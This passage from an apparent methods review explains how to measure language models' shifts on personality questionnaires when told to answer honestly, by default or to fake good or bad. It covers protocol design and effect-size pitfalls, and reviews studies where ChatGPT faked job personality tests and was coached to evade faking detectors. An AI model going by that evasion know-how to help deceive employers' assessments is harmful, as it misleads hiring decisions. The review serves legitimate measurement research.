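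Popa and colleagues used a single wording for each situation because they considered TRAIT not very sensitive to paraphrase. Lee and colleagues' figures cast some doubt on this. Switching between three instruction templates changed 31.6 percent of answers to TRAIT's Big Five items and 28.1 percent of answers to its Dark Triad items. These rates are lower than the 54.7 percent they found for a standard Dark Triad questionnaire, but they are not small. Changes in individual answers can cancel out over a thousand items, so the trait score may be much steadier than the answers, and a very large shift should not be attributed to the choice of wording. But a study that uses only one wording can't show whether a shift of a few percentage points comes from the situation or from how it was worded.

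Running the same prompt more often does not fix this. Suppose a model's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 from one wording to another, and 0.2 from one run to another of the same wording. With W wordings and R runs of each, the typical error of the average (its standard error) is

√(0.3² / W + 0.2² / (W × R)).

Running one wording fifty times gives an error of 0.30, almost all of it due to the wording. Running five wordings ten times each produces the same number of answers but lowers the error to 0.14.

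### Giving the questionnaire

Each condition needs a fresh conversation, so that a model's honest answers are not in its context when it fakes. Shao and colleagues sent every item as a separate request with no conversation history, so the order of the items made no difference. If the model gets the whole questionnaire at once, or one item after another in the same conversation, earlier answers can affect later ones. The researcher should then use several random orders and repeat the same orders in every condition. Tosato and colleagues found that keeping the conversation history made answers more variable in models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger models. Giving the whole questionnaire at once rather than item by item can also change how flattering the model's default answers are.

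Shao and colleagues compared two wordings of their instructions, but collected one set of answers in April 2026 and the other in late June. Providers update their models, so the differences may come from the wording, an update or both, as the researchers acknowledge. Mixing the requests from all conditions and sending them over the same few days avoids this problem.

Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Popa and colleagues used temperature 0, at which repeating a prompt mostly returns the same answer. Repeating prompts at a provider's default setting shows how much the answers vary in conditions closer to ordinary use.

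Reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before it answers, needs to be the same in all conditions or varied as a separate factor. Tosato and colleagues found that answers from Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude models varied more with reasoning on. In OpenAI's open-weight models, variation increased with the amount of reasoning. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model comes up with a different justification each time, which leads to a different answer.

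Missing answers matter most when they are unevenly spread. Shao and colleagues resubmitted an item up to four times if the reply was not a usable number, and 13.3 percent of items still had no answer. The rate was 1.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 37.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gaps were concentrated in traits relevant to self-presentation. Emotional stability was missing 27.4 percent of answers and conscientiousness 22.0 percent, compared with less than 3.4 percent for measures of dominance and harmful intent. Resubmitting can also hide refusals. If a model declines an item four times and then answers 6, the data include only the 6, and a reader cannot tell that the model usually declined.

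Instructions can change the refusal rate too. When Popa and colleagues explicitly told models to fake bad, most left fewer than 3 percent of items unanswered, but GPT-4.1 left 37.4 to 61.1 percent unanswered, with the highest rate in the court scenario. If a model answers different items in different conditions, subtracting one average from the other compares scores on different sets of questions.

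### A sample protocol

The following protocol tests one model answering as itself, on the Big Five.

1. Write a basic prompt with three parts: a sentence saying that the statements are about the AI model reading them, the seven-point scale, and a request to reply with one number. Write five versions of it. In two of the five, reverse the scale so that 1 means "very accurate", and convert those answers back before scoring.

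2. Use the basic prompt alone as the default condition. For the neutral, honest, fake-good and fake-bad conditions, add the matching instruction from the table above. Write five paraphrases of each instruction, all of similar length, and adjust any mention of the scale to fit. Ask two people who do not know the purpose of the study whether each set of five means the same thing, and whether any neutral or default version hints at honesty or evaluation.

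3. Pair the versions, so that the first basic prompt always goes with the first paraphrase of each instruction, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair gives its own estimate of the shift, and the spread of the five estimates shows how much depends on wording.

4. Choose 60 statements from a public-domain inventory, 12 for each trait, with at least 30 percent of each trait's statements scored in reverse. Have people rate how desirable each statement is in an adult and in an AI assistant. Record the desirable direction before collecting any answers, and analyze statements with near-neutral ratings separately.

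5. Send each statement as a separate request in a new conversation, with memory off and no other instructions. Use the same 60 statements in every condition.

6. Repeat every request ten times at the provider's default temperature. Five conditions, five versions, 60 statements and ten repeats make 15,000 requests.

7. Shuffle the requests from all conditions together and send them within a few days. Record the exact model version, the dates and all settings.

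8. Run the full set with reasoning off and again with reasoning on, if the model allows both. Report the two sets of results separately, as if they came from two respondents.

9. Save every raw reply and sort it as a usable number, a refusal, a statement that the item does not apply, or a formatting error. Resend a request only after a connection failure or a formatting error, at most three times, and keep the first reply. Report the share of each type by condition and trait, and calculate shifts only from statements that the model answered in both of the conditions being compared.

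10. As optional additions, run the deployment scenario and its control, a whole-questionnaire version with five fixed item orders, and a random sample of 100 TRAIT items per trait under the same five conditions.

11. Before the first request, write down which differences between conditions the study will report and how many missing answers would make a trait score unusable.

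## Calculating the shift and the position of the default answers

The researcher reduces thousands of answers to one score per trait and condition by averaging the repeats of each item, then the items for each trait. The table shows invented scores for one model on a five-point scale. The other worked examples below are also invented, except where they name a study.

| Trait | Fake-bad | Default | Fake-good | Shift from default to fake-good | Position of the default |
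|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | +0.4 | 0.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 | +0.3 | 0.91 |
| Extraversion | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.6 | +1.2 | 0.57 |
| Neuroticism | 4.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 0.82 |
| Openness | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 | +0.5 | 0.81 |

### The raw shift

Write G for the fake-good score, B for the fake-bad score, D for the default score and H for the honest score. The raw shift from the default is

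Δ = G − D.

Okada and colleagues multiply each trait's shift by +1 or −1 so that movement in the desirable direction is positive. A fall in neuroticism is desirable, so its shift in the table changes from −0.6 to +0.6. This correction raises the average shift across traits from 0.36 to 0.60. Under a fake-bad instruction, the corrected shift should be negative.

The choice of baseline changes the answer in a predictable way:

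G − H = (G − D) + (D − H).

If this model's honest agreeableness score is 4.2, its shift from honest to fake-good is 0.7. Of that shift, 0.3 is already present in the model's default answers, and the fake-good instruction adds the other 0.4.

### Dividing by a standard deviation

Okada and colleagues standardize the shift with a measure called d_z:

d_z = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts.

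Each persona in their study contributes one shift, so the calculation for one model and one trait uses 50 shifts. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* (Caldwell and Vigotsky, 2020) classes d_z as a signal-to-noise measure. It measures how consistent a change is, so a small but extremely consistent change can give a large d_z.

The effect size d_z, which is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, can be seriously misleading for language models because their answers often barely vary. Suppose a model's agreeableness score rises by 0.4 points on average over repeated runs, and the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.1. Then d_z is 4. If people's scores on the same questionnaire have a standard deviation of 0.7, the same shift is 0.57 human standard deviations. The d_z of 4 is correct, and it means that the score rose in practically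 every run. But comparing it with the 0.70 that Viswesvaran and Ones found for people tested twice would make it seem that the model fakes almost six times as much as people do.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, show how inflated effect sizes can get. They had four models answer the questions from 14 social science experiments, 1,000 times for each setup, at several temperatures. At the two lowest temperatures they found 12 effect sizes above 4.0, the largest 21.6, while no effect in the human studies exceeded 2.0. In some cases the model gave the same answer every time, so the standard deviation was zero and the effect size was undefined. These were not faking experiments, but dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates the effect size in any experiment.

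Using personas adds spread to the scores but doesn't fix d_z, because its denominator is the spread of the shifts. That depends on r, the correlation between the two sets of scores:

SD of the shifts = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂).

*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) uses made-up ratings of two films to show how the same averages, 8.7 and 7.7, can give different effect sizes. The effect size is 1.13 if different people rated each film, but d_z is 1.50 if the same ten people rated both and their ratings correlate at 0.73.

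With personas, d_z can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose one model raises each of its 50 characters' scores by about 0.7 points, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1 in both conditions and a correlation of 0.98 between them. The shifts then have a standard deviation of 0.2, so d_z is 3.5. A second model, when told to fake good, gives the same ideal profile for every character, which raises the average by 2 points. Its shifts have a standard deviation of 1, so its d_z is 2, lower than the first model's even though it distorted its answers far more. Dividing the average shift by the standard deviation of the honest scores (Glass's Δ) gives 0.7 and 2.0, which puts the models in the right order. Lakens recommends this measure when the treatment may have changed the spread of the scores as well as their average.

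When a model answers as itself, there is no group of respondents from which to calculate a standard deviation. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, distinguishes studies that treat a model as a population of responses to varied prompts from studies that treat it as one individual. Neither approach provides the spread between people that a human effect size uses. Caldwell and Vigotsky advise interpreting effects in their raw units where possible, which seems right here. A researcher can also report the shift in human standard deviations if a human sample has answered the same items in the same format. Researchers who report d_z should state what varied (personas, runs or wordings).

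### Yes-or-no scoring

Some questionnaires score each answer as simply high or low on the trait. Popa and colleagues use TRAIT this way, and a model's score is the proportion of high answers. Between the baseline and a faking condition, each item either stays the same, moves from low to high, or moves from high to low. Write n01 for the number of items that rise, n10 for the number that fall, and N for the total. The change in proportion is

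Δ = (n01 − n10) / N.

To find out whether the changes favor one direction, Popa and colleagues use McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that changed. If the instruction had no consistent effect, each of those items would be as likely to rise as to fall, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. They then compute a matched odds ratio, adding 0.5 to each count so that a zero causes no trouble, and convert it to a scale from −1 to 1:

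OR = (n01 + 0.5) / (n10 + 0.5)

Q = (OR − 1) / (OR + 1).

Q simplifies to (n01 − n10) / (n01 + n10 + 1), where the total number of items no longer appears. Two invented models with 1,000 items each illustrate this.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items that rise (n01) | 30 | 0 |
| Items that fall (n10) | 110 | 6 |
| Change in proportion | −8.0 points | −0.6 points |
| Odds ratio | 0.28 | 0.08 |
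| Q | −0.57 | −0.86 |
| Exact McNemar test | p < 0.001 | p = 0.03 |

Model B has the stronger Q although only six of its answers changed. Q measures how consistently the changes go in one direction. A reader who mistakes Q for the size of the change will rank these models in the wrong order. Popa and colleagues also report the change in proportion, and the two measures need to be read together.

The exact test is also stricter than it needs to be. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5 percent level, the exact test's false positive rate averaged 2 percent. They recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5 percent in their scenarios. For Model B,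 it lowers p from 0.031 to 0.016. The choice of test makes little difference when more than a hundred items change, but it can matter for traits that start near zero.

A bigger concern with TRAIT is that its items come in families of five, so a trait's 1,000 items come from only about 200 descriptions of behavior. If the answers within a family tend to change together, McNemar's test overstates the evidence, because it treats them as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found the same problem in ordinary benchmarks, where allowing for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large. The remedy is to treat each description, rather than each item, as the unit when estimating uncertainty.

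Temperature 0 can also distort the measured shift when answers are either high or low, because the model returns only its most likely answer. Suppose that at its usual temperature a model picks the high option on one item 60 percent of the time by default and 40 percent of the time when faking good. At temperature 0, this 20-point drop appears as a complete change from high to low. On another item, a 40-point drop from 95 to 55 percent doesn't appear at all, because high remains the most likely answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since it can shift the average score and increase the differences between items. Repeating each item at the normal temperature and averaging the answers avoids these problems.

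### The position of the default

The position of the default is

P = (D − B) / (G − B).

For agreeableness in the first table, the position is (4.5 − 1.4) / (4.9 − 1.4) = 3.1 / 3.5, or 0.89. For extraversion it is 1.6 / 2.8, or 0.57. The model's ordinary answers are most of the way to its best possible impression on agreeableness and a little over halfway on extraversion. Neuroticism doesn't need to be corrected for direction, because the top and bottom of the fraction both change sign.

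The position of the default answers is just a rescaling of three averages. It is not an established statistic, and there are no benchmarks for what counts as a high value. It can go above 1 if the default answers are more flattering than the fake-good ones, or below 0 if they are less flattering than the fake-bad ones. Those values are informative, so the researcher shouldn't trim them.

The position should appear alongside the gap it summarizes, G − D. A position of 0.9 means a gap of 0.35 points if the two faking scores are 3.5 points apart, but 0.05 points if they are half a point apart. When the faking scores are very close together, the position is mostly noise. If they are 0.2 points apart, an error of 0.1 in the default score moves the position by 0.5. Setting a minimum distance between the faking scores before collecting data, perhaps one point on a five-point scale, keeps such values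 out of the results. For the same reason, it is better to calculate the position from trait scores than to average the positions of individual items, since a few items with tiny ranges could dominate the average.

The three scores affect the position by different amounts. If the default agreeableness score were 0.1 higher, the position would rise by about 0.03, and if the fake-good score were 0.1 higher, it would fall by nearly as much. The same change in the fake-bad score would move it by only 0.003. So when the default is close to the fake-good score, small errors in the fake-bad score hardly affect the position. But a much milder fake-bad instruction would still lower it noticeably.

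### Comparing whole profiles

A researcher can summarize all five traits by averaging the absolute differences between two profiles. In the first table, the default and fake-good profiles are (0.4 + 0.3 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.60 points apart, and the fake-bad and fake-good profiles are 3.16 points apart. Because every default score lies between the two faking scores, the default profile as a whole is 1 − 0.60 / 3.16 = 0.81, or 81%, of the way from fake-bad to fake-good. Squaring the differences, averaging them and taking the square root gives 0.68 instead of 0.60 because this method puts more weight on the large gap in extraversion.

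Correlating the two profiles is a poor alternative because a correlation compares the pattern of highs and lows and ignores the overall level. A hypothetical ordinary respondent who scores 3.3 on each of the four approved traits and 2.7 on neuroticism would be 1.48 points from the fake-good profile on average, but would correlate with it at above 0.99, because neuroticism is the one low score in both profiles. The model's default profile is much closer, at 0.60 points, but has a lower correlation of 0.94. With only five traits, one of them scored in the opposite direction, nearly any respectable profile will correlate highly with the fake-good one.

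### Latent scores

A 7 for "Respect others" is probably easier to give than a 7 for "Am the life of the party", but averaging the answers counts a step from 6 to 7 the same on every item. The graded response model, which Okada and colleagues use for their rating items, estimates such differences from the data.

The model gives each respondent a trait level θ. Each item has a discrimination a, which sets how strongly the answers depend on the trait, and a series of thresholds κ, one for each step up the scale. On a seven-point item there are six thresholds, and the probability of answering k or higher is

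P(answer ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − κₖ₋₁)), for k = 2 to 7.

A reverse-scored item has a negative discrimination (a). An example item has a discrimination of 2, a threshold of 1 between answers 5 and 6, and a threshold of 3 between answers 6 and 7.

| Trait level θ | Chance of a 6 or higher | Chance of a 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 95% | 73% |

To score a respondent, the researcher runs this calculation backwards, looking for the trait levels that would make all of the respondent's answers likely. The researcher combines this evidence with a starting assumption that levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The latent score is the average of the plausible levels.

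Okada and colleagues fit one statistical model to the answers from all nine language models under both instructions, a total of 900 completed questionnaires in each format. Pooling is essential because if they had fitted the honest and fake-good answers separately, the starting assumption would have centered both sets near 0 and most of the shift would have disappeared.

The pooled fit assumes that each item relates to its trait in the same way under both instructions. This is doubtful if a model told to fake good responds to how admirable a statement sounds and stops using the persona's traits. Its latent "conscientiousness" score would then partly measure its preference for admirable-sounding answers. Scores near the top also depend on the starting assumption that trait levels follow a bell curve. If a respondent gives the most favorable answer to every item, no trait level is too high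 to fit the answers, and only this assumption keeps the estimate finite.

For forced-choice pairs, Okada and colleagues use a related statistical model in which the answer depends on the difference between the two statements' values of aθ, divided by √2. If an instruction raises both values equally, the answer doesn't change. This helps resist faking but also limits what the score can detect. Since the two statements in each pair are about equally desirable, an AI model that improved its self-description evenly on all five traits would raise both values together, and most of the improvement would cancel out. A small forced-choice shift could therefore mean that the model flattered itself very little, or that it flattered itself evenly across the traits.

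When a single model answers as itself, average scores are safer. Estimating item discriminations and thresholds requires respondents who differ from one another, and repeated runs of one model may hardly differ. A researcher could borrow these values from a human sample, but would have to assume that the items work the same way for a language model as for people.

### Ceilings and floors

To show how far a ceiling limited a shift, a researcher can report how much of the available room the shift used:

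(G − D) / (highest possible score − D).

In the first table, agreeableness rose by 0.4 out of a possible 0.5, or 80 percent, and extraversion rose by 1.2 out of a possible 1.6, or 75 percent. Extraversion's raw shift was three times as large, but both traits moved about the same fraction of the way to the highest possible score. For neuroticism, the distance is measured to the lowest possible score instead.

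If the default is already at the ceiling, the shift is 0 and the position is 1. The questionnaire can't record a higher score, so these numbers don't establish that the default is fully flattering. The floor limits how far a score can fall in the same way. Model B may have given only six high answers to begin with, in which case its change of −0.6 points would be the largest possible fall.

As a secondary result, the researcher can reasonably repeat the analysis using only items whose default scores leave room for a shift. The researcher should choose those items from one half of the runs and calculate the shift from the other half, because some items will have low default scores partly by chance, and those scores would rise a little on fresh runs even without an instruction to fake. Latent scores don't solve the ceiling problem, because when every answer is already at the top of the scale,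 nothing in the data distinguishes a good impression from a better one.

### Uncertainty over items and wordings

Twelve statements about agreeableness are a sample of the many that a questionnaire could have included. Miller recommends treating test questions this way and analyzing the difference on each question, which removes the variation that two conditions have in common. With n items, the standard error of the average shift is

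standard deviation of the item shifts / √n.

Suppose the average shift is 0.4 and the item shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5. With 12 items, the standard error is 0.14, and a 95 percent interval based on the t distribution, which allows for small samples, runs from 0.08 to 0.72. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites evidence that intervals based on the usual large-sample formula fail on small benchmarks.

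The most likely mistake is to count repeats as extra items. Ten runs of 12 items give 120 shifts, and using 120 in the formula shrinks the interval to between 0.31 and 0.49. That is too narrow, because ten answers to one statement are almost no evidence of how the model would answer a different one. Repeats make each item's average more precise, but once that average is steady, further runs add very little.

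The uncertainty due to prompt wording should be estimated separately. If five versions of the prompts give shifts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, with a standard error of 0.07 and an interval from 0.20 to 0.60. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, warns that a paraphrase with a new criterion is a different instrument and shouldn't count as another version of the same one.

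*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets a stricter standard that also requires equivalent versions to share the same answer format. The sample protocol's two reversed-scale versions would fail this standard. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), inverting the answer options of a 21-question depression inventory significantly lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and a Llama model, and slightly raised those of a Qwen model. Each shift compares two conditions that use the same version, so any effect of the reversal that is equal in both conditions cancels out. The researcher should still check whether the reversed versions give noticeably different shifts from the other three.

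A researcher can use a bootstrap to combine the uncertainty from the items and the versions. Each round draws 12 items and five versions at random from those in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculates every measure. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results for each measure form its interval. The position of the default especially needs the bootstrap because it is a ratio of scores that share the same items. With only five versions, the interval will be rough.

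### Refused and missing answers

Suppose a model answers only 500 of 1,000 items under a fake-bad instruction, and 90 percent of those answers are high on the trait. The 90 percent describes only the items it answered. If all the missing answers would have been low, the true figure is 450 out of 1,000, or 45 percent. If they would all have been high, it is 95 percent. In general, when a share m of the answers is missing and a proportion p of the rest are high, the score lies between

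p × (1 − m) and p × (1 − m) + m.

This much missing data is realistic, since GPT-4.1 left more than half of the items unanswered in one of Popa and colleagues' conditions. If the model's default score is 10 percent with no answers missing, the shift is between 35 and 85 points. If the default has gaps too, the smallest possible shift is the lower bound of the fake-bad score minus the upper bound of the default, and the largest is the upper bound of the fake-bad score minus the lower bound of the default. To find the bounds for rating items, the researcher fills each gap first with the lowest point on the scale and then with the highest.

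Missing answers in the fake-bad condition can distort the position of the default less than they distort the shift. If the same model scores 2 percent when faking good, its position is 0.81 with the lower fake-bad figure and 0.91 with the higher one. Missing answers in the default or fake-good condition would distort the position more, for the same reason that small errors in those scores matter more.

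Calculating the shift only from items answered in both conditions gives a single number, but it applies only to those items, which may be the mildest in the questionnaire. Reporting it with the bounds shows how much the result depends on the missing answers. The bounds assume that the model would otherwise have answered each unanswered item, which is reasonable after a formatting error but much less so when the model replied that the statement doesn't apply to an AI.

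## Experiments in which models were told to look good

In two kinds of experiment, researchers have told language models to look good. Okada and colleagues gave models honest and fake-good instructions and measured how much their answers differed between the two. Other researchers gave models a job description and a personality test, and checked whether the models' faked answers scored higher than people's. A model whose ordinary answers are already flattering could outscore people on a job test without changing its answers, so a higher score is not evidence of a large shift.

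### Fifty characters under two instructions

Okada and colleagues tested nine models from three companies: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano from OpenAI; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite from Google; and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. They collected the answers on two days in December 2025 and published the study in February 2026. Each request began with a description of one of the 50 characters and an instruction to answer as that person would. The honest or fake-good instruction followed, then a single statement or a pair of statements, which the model had to answer with one number.

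Each model answered the questionnaire four times as each character, once for each combination of the two instructions and two formats. One format had the model rate 60 statements separately, and the other presented the same statements as 30 pairs. This produced 180 answers per character, 9,000 per model and 81,000 in all. The researchers drew the characters' trait levels from bell curves centered on the human average. Roughly half of the characters were therefore below average on any given trait, which left the models plenty of room to improve on the profiles they were playing.

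Okada and colleagues built the pairs using desirability ratings that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had given each statement. The models rated the statements 25 at a time, in a new random order each round, and their average ratings correlated at 0.993. Because the two models could agree with each other and still misjudge what people admire, the researchers also compared them with human ratings. Britz and colleagues had published average desirability ratings of 500 English adjectives from large groups of people. Okada and colleagues drew 100 of these adjectives at random and had each model rate them ten times. Both models' averages correlated with the human averages at 0.95 (95 percent interval 0.93 to 0.97).

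This is good evidence that the models know in general what people approve of, but the check is less precise than the matching that depends on it. It covered single adjectives, while the questionnaire consists of statements. A correlation of 0.95 also leaves room for disagreement about individual items. If human ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the nine-point scale, predictions from a model's ratings would typically miss the human average by about 0.8 points. Items within a pair differed by at most 0.18 points in the models' ratings, so people may see a difference in some pairs that GPT-5 rated as nearly equal. This matters less for an experiment on models, since a model that is trying to look good presumably relies on its own judgment of what is desirable. However, the Claude models provided no ratings, so the matching works for them only if they share the judgments of GPT-5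 and Gemini.

The researchers dropped two statements about voting, and an optimization program then chose the 30 pairs from the remaining 98. It first minimized the largest rating gap within any pair, then the total mismatch across all pairs. The two statements in a pair had to measure different traits, and each trait had to appear in 12 pairs. One pair contains "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily", which the models rated 8.07 each. Another contains two low-rated statements, "Cut others to pieces" and "Dislike myself". The respondent says which statement is more accurate and by how much, on a seven-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. The choice is not strictly forced, because a respondent who sees no advantage in either statement can pick the midpoint.

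### Large shifts on ratings, small ones on pairs

Nine models and five traits give 45 shifts in each format.

| | Ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per character under each instruction | 60 | 30 |
| Answers that bear on each trait | 12 | 12, each shared with another trait |
| Size of the shifts | Consistently large | Much smaller, often close to zero |
| Correlation with the assigned traits | Often higher | Mostly 0.50 or above |

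On ratings, every model shifted all five traits in the desirable direction, making the characters more agreeable, conscientious, outgoing and open, and less neurotic. Okada and colleagues summarize each model by its d_z, the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, combined across the five traits. They treat values up to 0.2 as negligible and advise against using a questionnaire when the value is above 0.5. Most models were above 0.5 on ratings and at or below 0.5 on pairs.

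The reduction was greatest for the models with the largest shifts on ratings, but this is almost bound to happen when so many shifts on pairs are close to zero. Model size did not predict much. Some larger models still shifted noticeably in both formats, and some smaller ones hardly shifted on pairs.

Okada and colleagues describe the rating shifts as comparable in size to those of people told to fake, citing a 2023 meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues. They also advise caution, because the human studies used many different questionnaires and scoring methods. Another reason for caution is that d_z depends on how consistent the shifts are as well as how large. The direction of the shifts is much more certain, since all 45 went the same way. The researchers used only one wording of each instruction, but an accident of wording seems unlikely to explain such a consistent result.

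The small shifts on matched pairs don't show that the models flattered their characters any less than on ratings. The ratings improved on all five traits at once, and flattery spread evenly across traits barely changes scores on matched pairs.

A model could also stop answering in character without producing an average shift. Suppose a model told to make a good impression ignores the assigned traits, finds the statements in each pair equally admirable, and answers "about the same" every time. All 50 characters would then get the same middling profile. A very organized character might fall from 1 to 0 on conscientiousness while a very disorganized one rose from −1 to 0, for an average shift of 0. The questionnaire would seem to have resisted faking even though the answers no longer contained any information about the character. Correlating the fake-good scores with the assigned traits would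 reveal this, but Okada and colleagues compare the formats using correlations from the honest condition.

Measurement noise can also lower d_z. If the average shift is 0.5 and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, d_z is 1. If noise raises the standard deviation to 0.8, d_z falls to 0.63 although the average shift is the same. The paired questionnaire produced half as many answers, so some of the reduction in d_z may have come from less precise scores rather than better resistance to faking.

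### What the paired format costs

A format can also reduce the shift by losing information about the traits, so Okada and colleagues measured how well the honest scores recovered the assigned traits by correlating the two across the 50 characters. They count a correlation of 0.70 or above as strong, 0.50 to 0.70 as acceptable, and anything lower as insufficient.

Ratings often did better on this measure. Most models' correlations stayed at 0.50 or above on pairs, which Okada and colleagues describe as largely preserving the information about traits. That description seems a little generous at the lower end. A correlation of 0.50 means the assigned trait accounts for a quarter of the variation in the scores, and 0.70 means about half. A correlation of 0.50 may be enough to tell whether a group of characters differs on average, but it is a weak basis for describing any single character.

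The comparison also puts the paired format at a disadvantage, as the researchers acknowledge, because 30 answers contain less information than 60. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in test theory, gives a rough estimate of how much this could matter. If the paired scores correlated at 0.60 with the assigned traits, and random noise were the only reason the correlation was below 1, doubling the number of pairs would raise it to about 0.73, moving the questionnaire from acceptable to strong. The gain would be smaller if some of the shortfall had another cause, such as a model misunderstanding the character. Okada and colleagues suggest comparing the formats again with equal numbers of answers.

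Other research gives some support for using forced choice with models, though it included no instruction to fake. *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared forced-choice and rating versions of a Big Five questionnaire. It reports that the forced-choice version captured differences between models better and was less affected by temperature. But models answering as themselves have no assigned traits to check against, so larger differences between them are not necessarily more accurate.

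*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to examine how 50 assigned characters would handle their emotions in 500 scenarios. In the main experiment the model chose one of three strategies, and in a check it rated how likely the character was to use each one. Personality was related to strategy in largely the same way in both formats. More conscientious characters, for example, were less inclined to express what they genuinely felt. So switching from ratings to a choice need not change the profile a model produces when it hasn't been told to look good. This fits Okada and colleagues' view that answers shift less on pairs of statements because the statements are matched on desirability. However, the three strategies were not desirability-matched pairs, and the experiment did not test faking.

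For the study of self-presentation, the more serious limits of Okada and colleagues' experiment come from its conditions. GPT-5 was playing a character, so the shift they measured shows that it can make an irritable, disorganized person sound better, but not how it presents itself. The experiment also had no default or fake-bad condition, so it cannot show where a model's ordinary answers fall relative to its fake-good and fake-bad ones.

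### Models that take job tests

Psychologists who study hiring had a more practical worry, which was that a job applicant can copy a personality test into a chatbot and ask for the answers an employer would like. Faking used to require some understanding of the job and of what each question measured, which not every applicant had. If a chatbot has that understanding, any applicant can use it to fake the test.

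In the first of their two studies, Phillips and Robie (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper on two personality tests, one that people find fairly easy to fake and one that they find harder. According to Hogrefe, the researchers gave the models a job description, asked for ideal answers, and compared the results with those of students who had also been told to fake. Most of the models did at least as well as the students on the easier test, but most struggled on the harder one. The exception was GPT-4, which outscored 99.6 percent of the students on the easier test and 91.8 percent on the harder one.

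If the students' scores followed a bell curve, those ranks would put GPT-4 about 2.7 and 1.4 standard deviations above the average student. These are large margins over people who were also trying to look good, but they don't measure how much the instruction changed GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 might have scored nearly as high on the easier test without a job description. The students also had no job to gain, and some may not have tried very hard.

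The researchers also tried resetting the models before each question, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. According to Hogrefe, this made the answers fit the job less well. A study that sends every item in a new conversation may therefore underestimate how well a model can fake when it sees the whole test at once. Repeating the full instruction with each item, as Okada and colleagues did, should avoid part of this loss, but the model still cannot adjust one answer to fit another.

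In *Hacking the perfect score on high-stakes personality assessments with generative AI* (2024), the same two researchers tested 655 business students and several models on measures of conscientiousness and integrity. Akhtar reports in *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?* that ChatGPT models scored higher than the students, and that a forced-choice format reduced the models' advantage. Akhtar runs a company that sells forced-choice tests, but Hogrefe's account agrees with his on this point. In this format, respondents see a small set of phrases and pick the ones that describe them best and worst. One phrase might be about wanting better marks than other students, and another about doing just enough work to get the marks one wants.

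The models did less well on integrity. Hogrefe suggests that their training data contained less about integrity than about a trait like conscientiousness. This is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it. Some questions on an integrity test may also have less obvious best answers, which would make them harder for people too.

### Coaching and the detection of faking

In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025) looked at both trait scores and detection, because a high score is of little use to an applicant if the employer can see that it is fake. In each of two experiments, they compared 100 working adults from the research platform Prolific with 100 runs of ChatGPT. Both the people and the model had to present themselves as favorably as possible for a particular job. The researchers tested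 them with and without coaching, which consisted of information about the tools for catching fakers.

One of those tools was an impression-management scale, on which people score high by claiming to be unusually virtuous. The other was an overclaiming questionnaire, which asks how familiar the respondent is with people, places and things, some of them invented. Someone who claims to know a lot of the invented ones is exaggerating, or at least answering carelessly.

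Without coaching, ChatGPT could raise some of the scores that mattered for the job, but it did not consistently do better than the adults. Coaching barely changed impression-management scores for either group. But it reduced ChatGPT's overclaiming, and Hogrefe reports no meaningful difference afterwards between ChatGPT and the human fakers on that measure.

The two tools may differ because one is easier to avoid while still looking good. A respondent who knows that some items are invented can deny knowing them and still give a perfect answer to every personality question. To score lower on an impression-management scale, a respondent has to admit to small faults, which conflicts with the request to look as good as possible. If this explanation is right, a model told to look good but believable might do better on both, because claiming every virtue would no longer satisfy the request, but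 the experiments did not test this.

A person who overclaims by saying they recognize an invented place is probably showing off, but a language model may do it because it has been told to impress or because it produces plausible answers about things it has no information on. The drop in overclaiming after coaching shows that some of ChatGPT's claims depended on the prompt, so a fixed inability to tell real items from invented ones cannot explain all of them. The drop does not prove that ChatGPT had been trying to deceive anyone.

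### Why the job-test results differ

Models appeared to be better at faking than people in Phillips and Robie's studies, but the two appeared more evenly matched in later experiments by Robie and colleagues. Hogrefe concludes that performance depends on the trait and the testing context. Several differences between the studies could also have contributed to the different results.

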